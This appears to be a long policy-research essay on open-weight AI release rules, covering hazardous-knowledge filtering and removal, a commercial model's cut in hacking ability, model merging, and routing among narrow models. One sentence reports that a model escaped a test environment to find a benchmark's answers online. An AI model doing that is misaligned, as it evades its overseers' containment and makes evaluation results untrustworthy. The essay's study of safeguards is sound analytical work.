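compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict a subject equally well / that model's full training

A compute ratio of 1 means nothing is missing. In a small trial on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it kept, compared with 0.96 for filtered models. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. The ratios on the removed topic are well above zero because predicting a story depends largely on knowing ordinary English, so a regulator couldn't infer the danger of a public copy directly from its compute ratio.

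Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. On removed subjects, the gap between both kinds of model and an ordinary one widened with size. The researchers suggest this is because larger models learn more specialist material that can't be learned from general text. The results are encouraging, but they ran the two largest sizes only once each, and leading models are hundreds of times larger.

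Their recovery test was fairly gentle. They retrained each model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject, and GRAM resisted roughly as well as filtering did. The same training mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method, which is meant to make a finished model forget. But O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text in their attack, so GRAM's resistance to a determined attacker is unknown. It is also unknown whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

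GRAM's best result may be its performance when labels are incomplete. With half of the training text unlabeled, its compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Those two methods treat unlabeled text as general, so the core learns any hazardous knowledge it contains. In GRAM, a module that has begun to specialise seems to absorb most of what the model learns from similar unlabeled text. This could matter a great deal in practice, because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

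### Moving knowledge inside a finished model

GRAM doesn't help a developer that has already trained its model. For that case, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes REX, which moves hazardous knowledge into parts added to the model after training. Jin, Ma and colleagues tested it on three open-weight models, Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4. All three are mixture-of-experts models, and each of their layers contains 128 or 256 small networks called experts. A component called a router scores the experts for every token and uses only the top eight.

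REX has four steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most compared with general text. Copy them as new "target experts" and weaken the originals.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the target experts, while general text can't use them and changes only the original experts. Both kinds train the router.
3. Cut out the target experts and the router's entries for them, then apply a short round of unlearning to what is left.
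4. Put the target experts back, give the whole model ordinary instruction training, and cut them out again before publishing.

Two penalties in the second step teach the router where to send each token. The first depends on z, the average share of the router's weighting that goes to the target experts. In most of the experiments, the router incurs a penalty if z falls below 0.75 on hazardous text or rises above 0.02 on general text. A target expert with a tiny share could still get into the top eight, so the second penalty applies to the scores themselves on general text:

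penalty = max(0, 0.1 − (s₈ − h))

Here s₈ is the score of the eighth-best original expert and h is the highest score of any target expert. The penalty is zero once every target expert scores at least 0.1 below the cut-off.

The router only partly learned to send hazardous text to the target experts. On hazardous biology text, their share of the processing rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text it reached only 35–47%, so more than half of the processing still went through experts that stay in the public copy.

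The table gives each model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Target experts cut out | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Cut out, then unlearning | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Put back for instruction training, then cut out | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Instruction training without the target experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

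The fourth row is the version a developer would publish, and it beats every unlearning method that Jin, Ma and colleagues put through the same training. The last row is closer to what happens after release, when people fine-tune a copy with the target experts removed. The models regained between half and two-thirds of the accuracy they had lost, even though the training text contained no life-science material. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their scores before unlearning. This suggests that fine-tuning reverses the unlearning but not the effect of removing the experts, which alone lowered accuracy by only 9 to 20 points.

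Jin, Ma and colleagues did not try retraining the public copy on hazardous text, which would presumably restore more of the hazardous knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* regained none of it from harmless training. Those models were smaller and weaker, so the comparison is rough, but it favours keeping the knowledge out from the start.

REX also removes knowledge that people need. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell by 4 to 6 points after the biology cut and unlearning. Most of the loss was in biology and health, where accuracy dropped by 20 to 22 points. Instruction training restored only part of that accuracy, and a clinic or a medical student would notice the loss. The cybersecurity version of Gemma 4 dropped from 71.4% to 53.6% on school mathematics, though instruction training restored most of this.

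The target experts need as much protection as a closed model. Putting them back raised Qwen3.5 from 32.4% to 80.8%, so anyone who stole this fairly small set of weights could restore almost everything the developer had removed.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried a form of data removal on a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by training its earlier model K3 much further. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

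The company then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and succeeds if it can make the program run code of its choosing within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
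| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Further training added 57.2 points to K3's score, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot may have missed a lot of security material, in which case a better filter would help. Or the model may have learned most of its hacking from ordinary programming, which would leave little more to filter. Moonshot's figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second probably accounts for a good part of the result. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it uses memory, and keep testing until something works, just as a good programmer does to fix a bug.

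Moonshot also started on K3.1 Pro only after K3 had finished its main training, so unlike *Deep Ignorance*, the removal did not test filtering from the beginning.

K3 itself is some evidence that data matters, because it was strong in general but weak at hacking. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and suggests that this might explain the weakness. Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity work would leave few examples of hacking in those outputs. The weakness did not last once Moonshot trained the model further.

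A drop from 90.5% to 81% would probably do little more than slow an attacker down. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model that solves 81% of tasks in three attempts would solve about 94% in five. Real tasks vary in difficulty, though, and the model may fail some of them no matter how many attempts it gets.

The drop matters more under a rule that compares models with each other than under a fixed limit on hazard, which would probably treat 81% and 90.5% alike. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with an open model, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's test, the model would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash without the removal, but the released version does not. Judged on this test alone, the removal could have moved the model from L2 to L1 under levels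 like DeepSeek's.

Moonshot produced these figures using its own test. The British and American institutes assessed K3 in July using ExploitBench, which also measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Running ExploitBench on both versions of K3.1 Pro would be a useful check. Still, Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

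### Dangerous combinations of harmless skills

The Kimi result points to a limit on all these methods. They work best when the hazard is a set of facts that a model could learn only from particular documents, such as the mutations that let a certain virus spread through the air, and less well when it is a combination of skills that are harmless on their own. Someone planning a fraud might need a model that can write persuasively, imitate a bank's style and keep track of many conversations, but a charity's fundraising office could use all of those skills too.

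Much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine would also help someone make a biological weapon, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap this much. If a developer removes only a narrow set of material, some of the danger remains, but removing a broader set makes the model worse at medicine.

A low score on a quiz like WMDP-Bio is not enough to show that a removal has worked, because a model could score no better than chance and still complete a dangerous project with a few textbooks in its prompt. The public copy needs the same worst-case testing as any other open model, with relevant documents supplied.

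Loss of control is even harder to prevent by filtering training data, because there is no obvious set of documents to leave out. Constantin reports that in August K3 escaped from a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering doesn't remove tendencies, it won't reliably remove a tendency to evade restrictions.

### Which tier the public copy belongs in

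A rule that sorts models by hazard could put the public copy of a general model in the open tier, as long as the hazardous part stayed removed. The evidence so far suggests that it does for factual knowledge that a developer filters out before training, at least in small models. The evidence is much weaker for hacking and for knowledge that a developer removes after training.

Moonshot AI removed some hacking material from the public copy of its model, but a rule that sorts models by breadth would still keep that copy closed because it remains general-purpose. It can also work as an agent. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one internal test, the model built a simulator of human walking over 167 separate assignments, reviewing its own results and changing its approach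 when something failed.

Removing a named subject does very little about unforeseen misuse or unsupervised agents, the main worries behind the breadth rule. A developer could in principle try to put the ability to plan long tasks into a removable module. None of these studies tested this, and it would be difficult because planning appears in almost every kind of text and people want it for almost every kind of work.

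A regulator that allows open release of a general model once its hazardous modules or experts are removed should treat the removed parts as closed-tier weights. It should also ask what it would cost an outsider to train a replacement, since anyone with the public copy could then merge that replacement into the model.

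## Rebuilding general ability from separately released parts

People already merge models that other developers specialised for different jobs. This is a problem for a rule that judges each model separately, because developers could openly release several narrow models that someone else then merges into a model the rule would have kept closed.

The published methods work mainly when the specialists were trained from the same starting model. The specialists that merge well are nearly all copies of one general language model, each trained further on its own subject. Nobody can average the weights of a chess engine and a transcription model, because the two have different architectures.

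### Adding weight differences

The simplest method takes only subtraction and addition. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector as the change that fine-tuning makes to a base model's weights:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base

Here θ_base stands for the base model's weights and θᵢ for those of a copy fine-tuned for task i. To combine n specialists, a developer adds their task vectors to the base:

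θ_new = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

The number λ sets how strongly the changes apply. With a single task vector and λ = 1, the result is the fine-tuned specialist. The sum combines weights in the same position across models, so all the models must have the same architecture.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in a maths specialist and 0.48 in a legal one. The changes are +0.03 and −0.02, so with λ = 1 the merged weight is 0.51. The changes partly cancel, and the merged model loses some of what each specialist learned. The TIES method limits this loss by dropping changes that conflict.

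Merging models takes no training data and hardly any computing power. *Model Merging* (2026) describes how people build new models from the many fine-tuned ones on Hugging Face, often without access to the data used to train them. Merging can also combine skills, so a developer can make a model that codes in Japanese from one that writes code and one that speaks Japanese.

Developers have also published weight differences without the full model. In 2023 the team behind Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA, released only the difference between its weights and LLaMA's, because Meta's licence did not allow the team to redistribute the original. Anyone who had LLaMA's weights could add the difference to them and get the complete chatbot. The difference file was not a working model by itself, so a regulator who tested only that file would have learned nothing about what the complete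 chatbot could do.

### How quickly the gains level off

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured what each additional specialist contributes. They trained nine specialists in mathematics, science and programming from each of several base models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and evaluated 10,866 merges. The average prediction error, or loss, closely followed this formula:

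L(N, k) = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

N is the size of the base, k the number of specialists, and b a small correction. L∞(N) is a floor that adding specialists cannot lower, and A(N) sets how much merging can improve on a single specialist. The 1/k shape comes from averaging. Each specialist's changes are partly useful to all the subjects and partly specific to its own, and the variation between specialists shrinks in proportion to 1/k as more are averaged.

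If b is zero, the second specialist lowers the loss by A/2 and the sixth by A/30. In the measurements, five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement that nine gave, and six gave about 90%. Scores on ordinary tests levelled off earlier, which for two Llama models was at around three specialists.

The floor on loss, which depends on the size of the base model, matters more for a release rule. With all nine specialists merged, the average loss was 0.739 on the smallest base model and 0.430 on one with 32 billion parameters. Someone restricted to small base models can't make up that difference by adding more specialists of the same kind.

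*Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) found a similar limit with customer-support models. Merging several specialists did not match training one model on all the tasks together, and adding a fourth specialist to a merge of three did not raise the average score.

### Libraries of small add-ons

Many specialists on public sites are not complete models but LoRA modules, small sets of extra weights that attach to a particular base. For a block of weights W, the module supplies two thin matrices, B and A, and the user runs:

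W_new = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A module of rank 16, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, contains about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. People can therefore keep a library of modules for one base and combine the ones they want.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) tested whether merging narrow modules can rebuild broader ability, using modules for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, all built on the same Qwen2.5 base. Only the merged models were competent at all three. Merging did the most damage when two modules often gave confident but different answers to the same questions. Researchers can measure this disagreement before merging, so a regulator could use it to estimate which public modules would combine well.

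Other results with add-ons conflict. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compressed six full-size experts into low-rank add-ons. The best mixture of a base and six add-ons scored 47.2 on general tests, compared with 45.5 for the full-size version, which had more than three times as many parameters. Knowledge needed very little space in that mixture, where the news add-on took 99.96% less memory than the full expert, but the maths add-on took only 31% less.

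But Kumaresan (2026), in *KALAVAI*, found that joining rank-8 add-ons gave almost no benefit and joining rank-64 add-ons caused a 14% loss, but joining fully trained specialists gave a clear gain. The results may differ because Pirchert and colleagues compressed fully trained experts, while Kumaresan trained the add-ons directly, on a much smaller model.

Adding parts doesn't always help, either. In the *FlexMoRE* tests, the base with only the full-size maths expert scored 47.8, slightly more than either seven-part mixture. The tests mostly covered general knowledge and reasoning, where experts in news or creative writing could add little.

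### Experts trained apart and joined in one model

Averaging combines all the specialists into one set of weights. A mixture of experts instead keeps each specialist's MLP (feed-forward block) separate in every layer, and a router chooses between them.

Branch-Train-MiX, a method from 2024, combines separately trained models into one. Developers copy a model several times and train each copy on a different subject. They then put the copies' feed-forward blocks side by side, average most of the other weights, and train the combined model on the data from all the subjects. This last step is a serious obstacle when the specialist models belong to different organisations, because somebody needs access to everyone's data.

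In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement. Most of them worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that wanted to let hospitals and companies contribute to a shared model without handing over their records. The team first trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text, then trained seven experts on 50 billion tokens each. The experts covered news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit.

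Each expert started as a copy of the base's feed-forward blocks and trained alongside the original blocks, which stayed frozen along with the attention layers. Because all seven experts learned to work with the same original blocks, they also learned to work with each other to some extent. Each expert also learned its own row of the router's weights, initialized from an average of its documents. The researchers then joined the experts by stacking the blocks and the rows. Briefly tuning the router on public data at the end helped a little but wasn't essential.

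*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor called BAR. The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already finished its training as an assistant, and added four experts. The maths and code experts went through a large specialist training run, then fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning. The tool-use and safety experts had only the fine-tuning. After joining all four to the original model, the researchers trained only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning examples.

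The table shows average test scores. The columns use different tests, so they are comparable only from top to bottom.

| | FlexOlmo, base + 3 experts | FlexOlmo, base + 7 experts | BAR, base + 4 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 36.9 | 42.4 | 31.3 |
| Best single part | 42.5 (maths) | 42.4 (the base) | 39.3 (maths) |
| Joined model | 47.8 | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| Joint training on all the data | 51.5 | Not measured | 50.5 |

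The joined models beat their best parts by 5 to 10 points. The smaller FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points below joint training, and BAR scored 1.4 below. When Shi and colleagues limited joint training to the computing power FlexOlmo had used, the jointly trained model scored 46.3, slightly below the joined model. So training the parts separately reduced quality only a little, though it made the models bigger. FlexOlmo with all its experts has 37 billion parameters and uses about 20 billion of them on each token.

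Much of BAR's gain came from combining abilities its parts already had. Maths rose from 23.6 to 56.2, code from 11.8 to 49.9 and tool use from 25.3 to 45.6, but knowledge didn't change, reasoning rose by one point, and chat fell from 48.9 to 38.7. FlexOlmo is better evidence that combining parts can make a model more broadly capable. It scored 60.4 on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, while none of its parts scored above 56.5.

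BAR's average also kept rising as experts were added, from 31.3 to 38.9, 42.3, 46.5 and 49.1. This is compatible with the levelling off that Wang and colleagues found. Their specialists covered related subjects and shared one set of averaged weights, whereas each BAR expert had its own blocks and supplied a skill that the tests scored separately. A regulator should expect returns to fall quickly when similar specialists are combined, but not necessarily when the specialists are chosen to fill gaps.

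Kumaresan's results fit this. Three specialists in code, science and fiction, joined by a trained router, had 6.5% to 7.7% lower loss than the best of the three, across models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With 20 specialists, ten of them in different languages, the gain over the best one was 16.7%. The gain was largest on text the base model could barely predict, such as Yoruba. However, the model joined from three specialists was only 0.5% better than a single model of the same original size trained on all three subjects, and a larger model trained in the ordinary way beat it.

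### What the parts must have in common

These methods fail badly when the parts have diverged too much. Morrison and colleagues also tried simple weight averaging on experts that had been through the large specialist training run, and the resulting model scored 6.5, far below the untouched base. When Shi and colleagues left out the step that trains each expert beside the frozen original, their four-part model scored 38.8, less than its maths expert alone. Combining the models' outputs can fail too. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) reports that, with more than two specialists, the combination often finished a piece of code and then produced gibberish, probably because the models' predictions of when to stop conflicted.

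Parts can be combined even if they weren't designed for it, as long as they come from the same base model and someone trains a good router. In Morrison and colleagues' comparison, a Branch-Train-MiX model built from fully independent copies scored 46.7, not far behind BAR. When Kumaresan started specialists from different stages of one base model's training, the combined model's improvement over the base fell only from 10.4% to 9.4%.

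But every one of these projects began with a general language model, and the maths and news experts add narrow abilities to it. A FlexOlmo expert consists mainly of feed-forward blocks, and a user needs the base model's other layers to process a sentence with it. The published experts are therefore close to useless if a rule keeps the base closed. If the base is open, the public already has a general model, which the experts improve.

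The important decision is therefore whether the base model belongs in the open tier. A strict breadth rule would exclude it, since a language model trained on a trillion tokens of web text is not narrow. It may well qualify under a rule that exempts weak general models, but the regulator then has to allow for what experts could add. In these studies, experts added 10 to 18 points to the 7-billion-parameter models' scores on the researchers' own averages, which is a large gain for a small model but far from enough to match hosted frontier models.

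Access to the base model also makes it easier to undo a specialist's narrowness. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* blended customer-support specialists with their own base models. Cutting the specialist's share of the blend from 70% to 30% raised scores outside its job from 32.9 to 40.1 on one group of tests, but lowered scores on the job from 64.9 to 57.5. This required no training, so anyone with the base model can partly reverse the narrowness of such a specialist.

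Strong general models are already public, so people don't need to assemble one from parts. The more immediate concern is a single add-on that gives an open base model a dangerous skill it lacked. Under a hazard-based rule, that add-on alone may be enough to move the combination into the closed tier.

### Counting files, families or assembled systems

Suppose a rule lets developers publish any language model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, an expert with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes:

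6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

The developer may publish one such expert. Eight of them take 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP in total, almost seven times the limit, so whether the developer may publish all eight depends on whether the rule counts compute for each expert separately or for all of them together.

| What the rule counts | Decision on the eight experts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
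| Each file | All open | A developer can divide a large model into permitted parts |
| The whole family | Over the limit from the second expert on | It can close large collections of weak models |
| Tested ability of the assembled system | Open or closed according to the results | Evaluators can't test parts that nobody has made yet |

A family total must count shared training only once. If a trillion of each expert's tokens went into a shared base, the regulator should count that base once and add the eight specialist runs, for a total of 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The family still crosses the limit with its second expert. That would be awkward if a bank built the first expert and a hospital built the second, because the hospital could not publish its model even though it was no more capable than the bank's.

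The total training compute can also stay below a threshold when combining the parts produces a real improvement. FlexOlmo's base model took about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and each expert added roughly 2 × 10^21. All the parts together used less than 10^23 FLOP, yet the combined model scores 10 points higher than the base.

Testing the assembled system measures what the regulator cares about, but the number of possible systems grows quickly with the number of experts. Eight experts can form 255 combinations, and 20 can form more than a million. Evaluators could reasonably test each expert with the base and then all of them together, which takes nine tests for eight experts. Testing only the complete set would be a mistake, because Pirchert and colleagues found that one expert with the base could beat the full mixture.

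An evaluator can also test the base model before the experts exist by training it directly on a broad set of specialist material and measuring how capable it becomes. This is a reasonable substitute for joining parts, which gave results close to joint training on the same data. OpenAI ran the same kind of worst-case test on gpt-oss, but here the evaluator should assume the combined budget and data of everyone likely to contribute a part, because no single contributor needs to fund the whole model.

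### What the EU's one-third test would catch

The EU already has parts of a family rule. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that its provider modifies after the main training run still counts as the same model, even if the changes come after release. A company that turned one base model into eight specialists would therefore count as the provider of one model. If it trained each specialist from scratch, they would count as eight models, but they would be much harder to join.

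The Commission also adds up the compute of merged models, but eight experts at 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP each total about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Reaching the threshold would take about 120 experts of that size.

The one-third test applies to other companies that modify a model, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases above the threshold as exceptional. According to the law firm Freshfields, companies that don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

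The results for the models in this section are uneven:

| Modification by another company | Share of the base's training compute | Over one third? |
|---|---|---|
| One FlexOlmo expert (50 billion tokens on a base trained on 1 trillion) | About 5% | No |
| All seven FlexOlmo experts, added together | About 35% | Just |
| One expert from the worked example (1 trillion tokens on the same base) | 100% | Yes |

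These shares ignore the small amount of extra compute needed to run the frozen blocks during training. The test would catch a company that retrains a model heavily, but not seven companies that each add a modest expert. Someone who then combines the seven experts does very little training, so the outcome may depend on whether a regulator also counts the training done by the people who made the parts.

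A compute test is a poor guide to what a modification achieves. Morrison and colleagues made their tool-use expert with fine-tuning alone, and it raised the tool-use score from 25.3 to 46.4. For a rule about agents, that expert could matter more than a history or law expert that took far more compute to train.

Crossing the one-third threshold also has limited consequences. Orrick notes that the new provider's duties cover only the modification, and the test never applies to the original provider. The test comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines and determines who has a provider's duties, not who may publish weights. Anyone using the one-third figure in a release rule would need a separate reason to think that changes become dangerous at that point.

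### Designing a rule that is hard to game

A rule that assesses each file separately gives developers a reason to divide their models. A general model can also be trained whole and divided afterward. In May 2026 Ai2 released EMO, a mixture-of-experts model whose experts become organized by subject during training. Ai2's *EMO* (2026) reports that a user can run 12.5% of the experts on a given task with almost the performance of the whole model, and that all the experts together still make a strong general model. An evaluator who had only one subset might take it for a modest specialist model.

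Most modular projects divide a model for ordinary reasons. Ai2, for example, published EMO openly and had no release limit to avoid. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes the Danish Foundation Models project, whose researchers built FlexMoRE so that institutions with confidential records could each train a part. The researchers also want people to be able to download the parts for a few languages and subjects and run them together on their own machines. A rule that treated every divided model as an attempt at evasion would stop this work, which offers much of the privacy and local control that people want from open models.

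A regulator can require developers to declare which base model each part belongs to and which other parts it works with, so the regulator doesn't need to guess at their motives. Evaluators can check the declared base by comparing weights. For example, the frozen layers in a FlexOlmo expert are identical to the base's. A weight difference like Vicuna's would be treated as the model it produces when added to its base, and a LoRA module would be treated as the module and its base together. Evaluators would then test the combination a user would run.

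The remaining case is parts released by people who don't know each other. If three harmless specialist models are merged into a dangerous one, none of their contributors has broken the rule, and the person who merged them may be anonymous. Freshfields says the EU usually treats the coordinator of a consortium as the provider, but a public model library may have no coordinator. The developer of the base model is the only party that is always identifiable, and publishing the base makes the later merges possible. It is fairer to ask that developer to leave a wide enough safety margin before release than to hold a later contributor responsible for all the earlier releases.

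## Routing tasks among many open narrow models

People can keep models separate and send each task to a suitable one, instead of merging their weights. The models then don't need to share a base model or architecture, so one system can include a chess engine, a transcription model and a protein-design tool.

### Broad ability from bounded services

Drexler (2019) described this idea before today's chatbots existed. *Reframing Superintelligence* called it "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating text or coordinating other systems. Companies already work this way. A chemical firm hires specialists in organic chemistry, finance and mechanical engineering instead of looking for one person who has mastered all three, and the managers who coordinate them know only a little of each field.

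Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. Narrow services are small tiles, but enough of them can cover as much as the large tile of a broad service. A service that develops new services can fill gaps. Drexler concludes that the whole collection would amount to general AI, without any single general agent.

Drexler saw this as mostly good news because developers can test and control bounded services more easily than one all-purpose agent. However, he also listed help for bad actors among the risks. His argument poses a problem for a rule that judges each model separately, because every model could pass as narrow while together they did most of what a closed assistant does.

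However, a service that does one bounded task may still contain broad knowledge. Drexler suggests that an excellent translation system could draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering. Anyone who downloaded its weights could try to use that knowledge for other purposes, as with the insurer's claims model. In a later essay, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that the services picture fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from what the report anticipated. Many of today's AI services are general language models doing narrow jobs.

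Developers build such systems in three main ways. A router picks one model for each request, a pooling system combines several models' answers, and a coordinator splits a job into steps and calls models and tools as it goes.

### Choosing one model per request

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Avengers*, built a router that requires no training of its own:

1. An existing embedding model turns sample questions into lists of numbers, so that similar questions get similar numbers.
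2. A standard program sorts the questions into 64 groups.
3. The researchers record how well each model does on each group.
4. A new question goes to the best model for the nearest group. That model answers ten times, and the most common answer wins.

The system used ten open models of about seven billion parameters each. Across 15 tests of mathematics, code, logic, knowledge and emotion recognition, it averaged 70.5, compared with 69.2 for GPT-4.1, OpenAI's flagship model of April 2025. The best of the ten models averaged 60.9 on its own.

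Much of this success comes from answering each question repeatedly. On the tests other than code, the system averaged 59.2 with one answer per question and 67.0 with ten. Zhang and colleagues also gave the small models and rival routers repeated attempts, but do not mention doing so for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 still scored much higher where knowledge mattered most, with 88.8% on a medical exam against the system's 73.9%.

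The ten models were broader than a transcription model. About half the questions from one science test went to Fin-R1, a model its developers specialised for finance. A finance model that can answer science questions is a general model with a speciality, and a strict breadth rule would probably prevent its open release.

More recent benchmarks suggest that routers are still not very good at choosing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared routers on a shared set of models and questions. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the averages for the small models:

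| How the system chooses a model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| The best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| The Avengers router | 71.9% |
| The best single model for each test | 73.1% |
| A perfect router | 91.6% |

A perfect router would always pick a model that answers correctly, if there is one. The real router scored only four points higher than the best single model. It distinguished mathematics from code, but it was bad at identifying the questions that only a few models could answer. When no more than three of the 20 models were right, it chose one of them only 24.6% of the time.

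Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found the same pattern with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The best router on each benchmark scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, and the top five methods differed by an average of 0.22 points. The routers had mostly learned which models were good overall, not which would get a particular question right. Ten times as much training data, combined with larger encoders and more thorough training, raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points.

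A perfect router's score can overstate the models' ability because it counts lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) criticises earlier estimates for a similar upward bias. Lu and colleagues checked for this effect on one benchmark by taking the majority of ten answers from each model, which lowered the perfect router's score only from 82.7% to 81.7%.

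Poor routing offers little protection against someone who wants one particular dangerous skill. A person looking for help with virology can choose the virology model without a router.

### Pooling several answers

In a mixture of agents, several models answer the same question. Another model, the aggregator, reads their answers and writes a new one, and this can repeat in further layers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that combining the answers into a new one did much better than picking one of them, and that using several different models helped.

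Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, disputed the value of mixing different models. They used the same aggregator to combine either one answer from each of six open models or six answers from the strongest of them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with a reference, the mixture won 59.1% of the time and the combined answers from the strongest model won 65.7%. A single answer from that model won 53.1%.

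They also tried three specialists: a general question-answering model, a coding model and a maths model. Six answers from the best specialist for each subject beat all 13 mixtures on every subject. The best mixture averaged 60.0 across the three subjects, compared with 62.7 for the specialists. But this required knowing which specialist suited each subject, so the result favours good routing over mixing. On a combined test that the researchers designed to favour mixtures, only two mixtures came out ahead, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

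The likely reason is that weak answers mislead the aggregator. In more than 200 experiments, Li, Lin and colleagues found that both quality and variety helped, but the best results usually came from high-quality answers with fairly little variety. Small models also make poor aggregators. When Zhang and colleagues pooled their ten models in this way, the average was 56.7, far below the router's.

Pooling can still produce a better answer than any of the originals, but it requires an aggregator that can judge and combine work on almost any subject. The AlpacaEval experiment used a general chat model with 110 billion parameters as the aggregator.

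### Coordinating models and tools

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinator model with eight billion parameters, trained at NVIDIA. For each job, the coordinator repeatedly reasons about what to do next, calls a tool or another model, and reads the result, for up to 50 turns. Training rewarded it for correct answers, low cost, speed and following the user's preferences about tools.

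The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam and the average cost per question across that test and a second one, FRAMES. The basic tools include web search and a program for running code.

| System | What it could call | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the untrained starting model | Basic tools | 4.7% | 1.3 cents |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools and other models | 30.6% | 27.6 cents |
| The trained coordinator | Basic tools and other models | 37.1% | 9.2 cents |
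| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1% | 30.2 cents |

The eight-billion-parameter coordinator that appears to beat GPT-5 could itself call GPT-5. Across three benchmarks, it made about 8.2 calls per task, including 1.6 to GPT-5 and 1.7 to the smaller GPT-5-mini. These two closed models received about two-thirds of its calls to other models, while the specialised maths models received almost none. In a pilot study, the untrained Qwen3-8B passed 73% of problems to GPT-5.

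Su and colleagues also tested the coordinator with a set of models it had not seen in training, including closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the score fell to 22.0%. They report no results for a set of only open models, so a regulator can't use the experiment to judge how well people without access to GPT-5 could replace it.

By August 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro, a single open-weight general model, scored 60.0% on the same exam with tools. The comparison is rough because Su and colleagues used only the text questions, but a year of progress in open general models appears to have raised scores much more than good coordination did.

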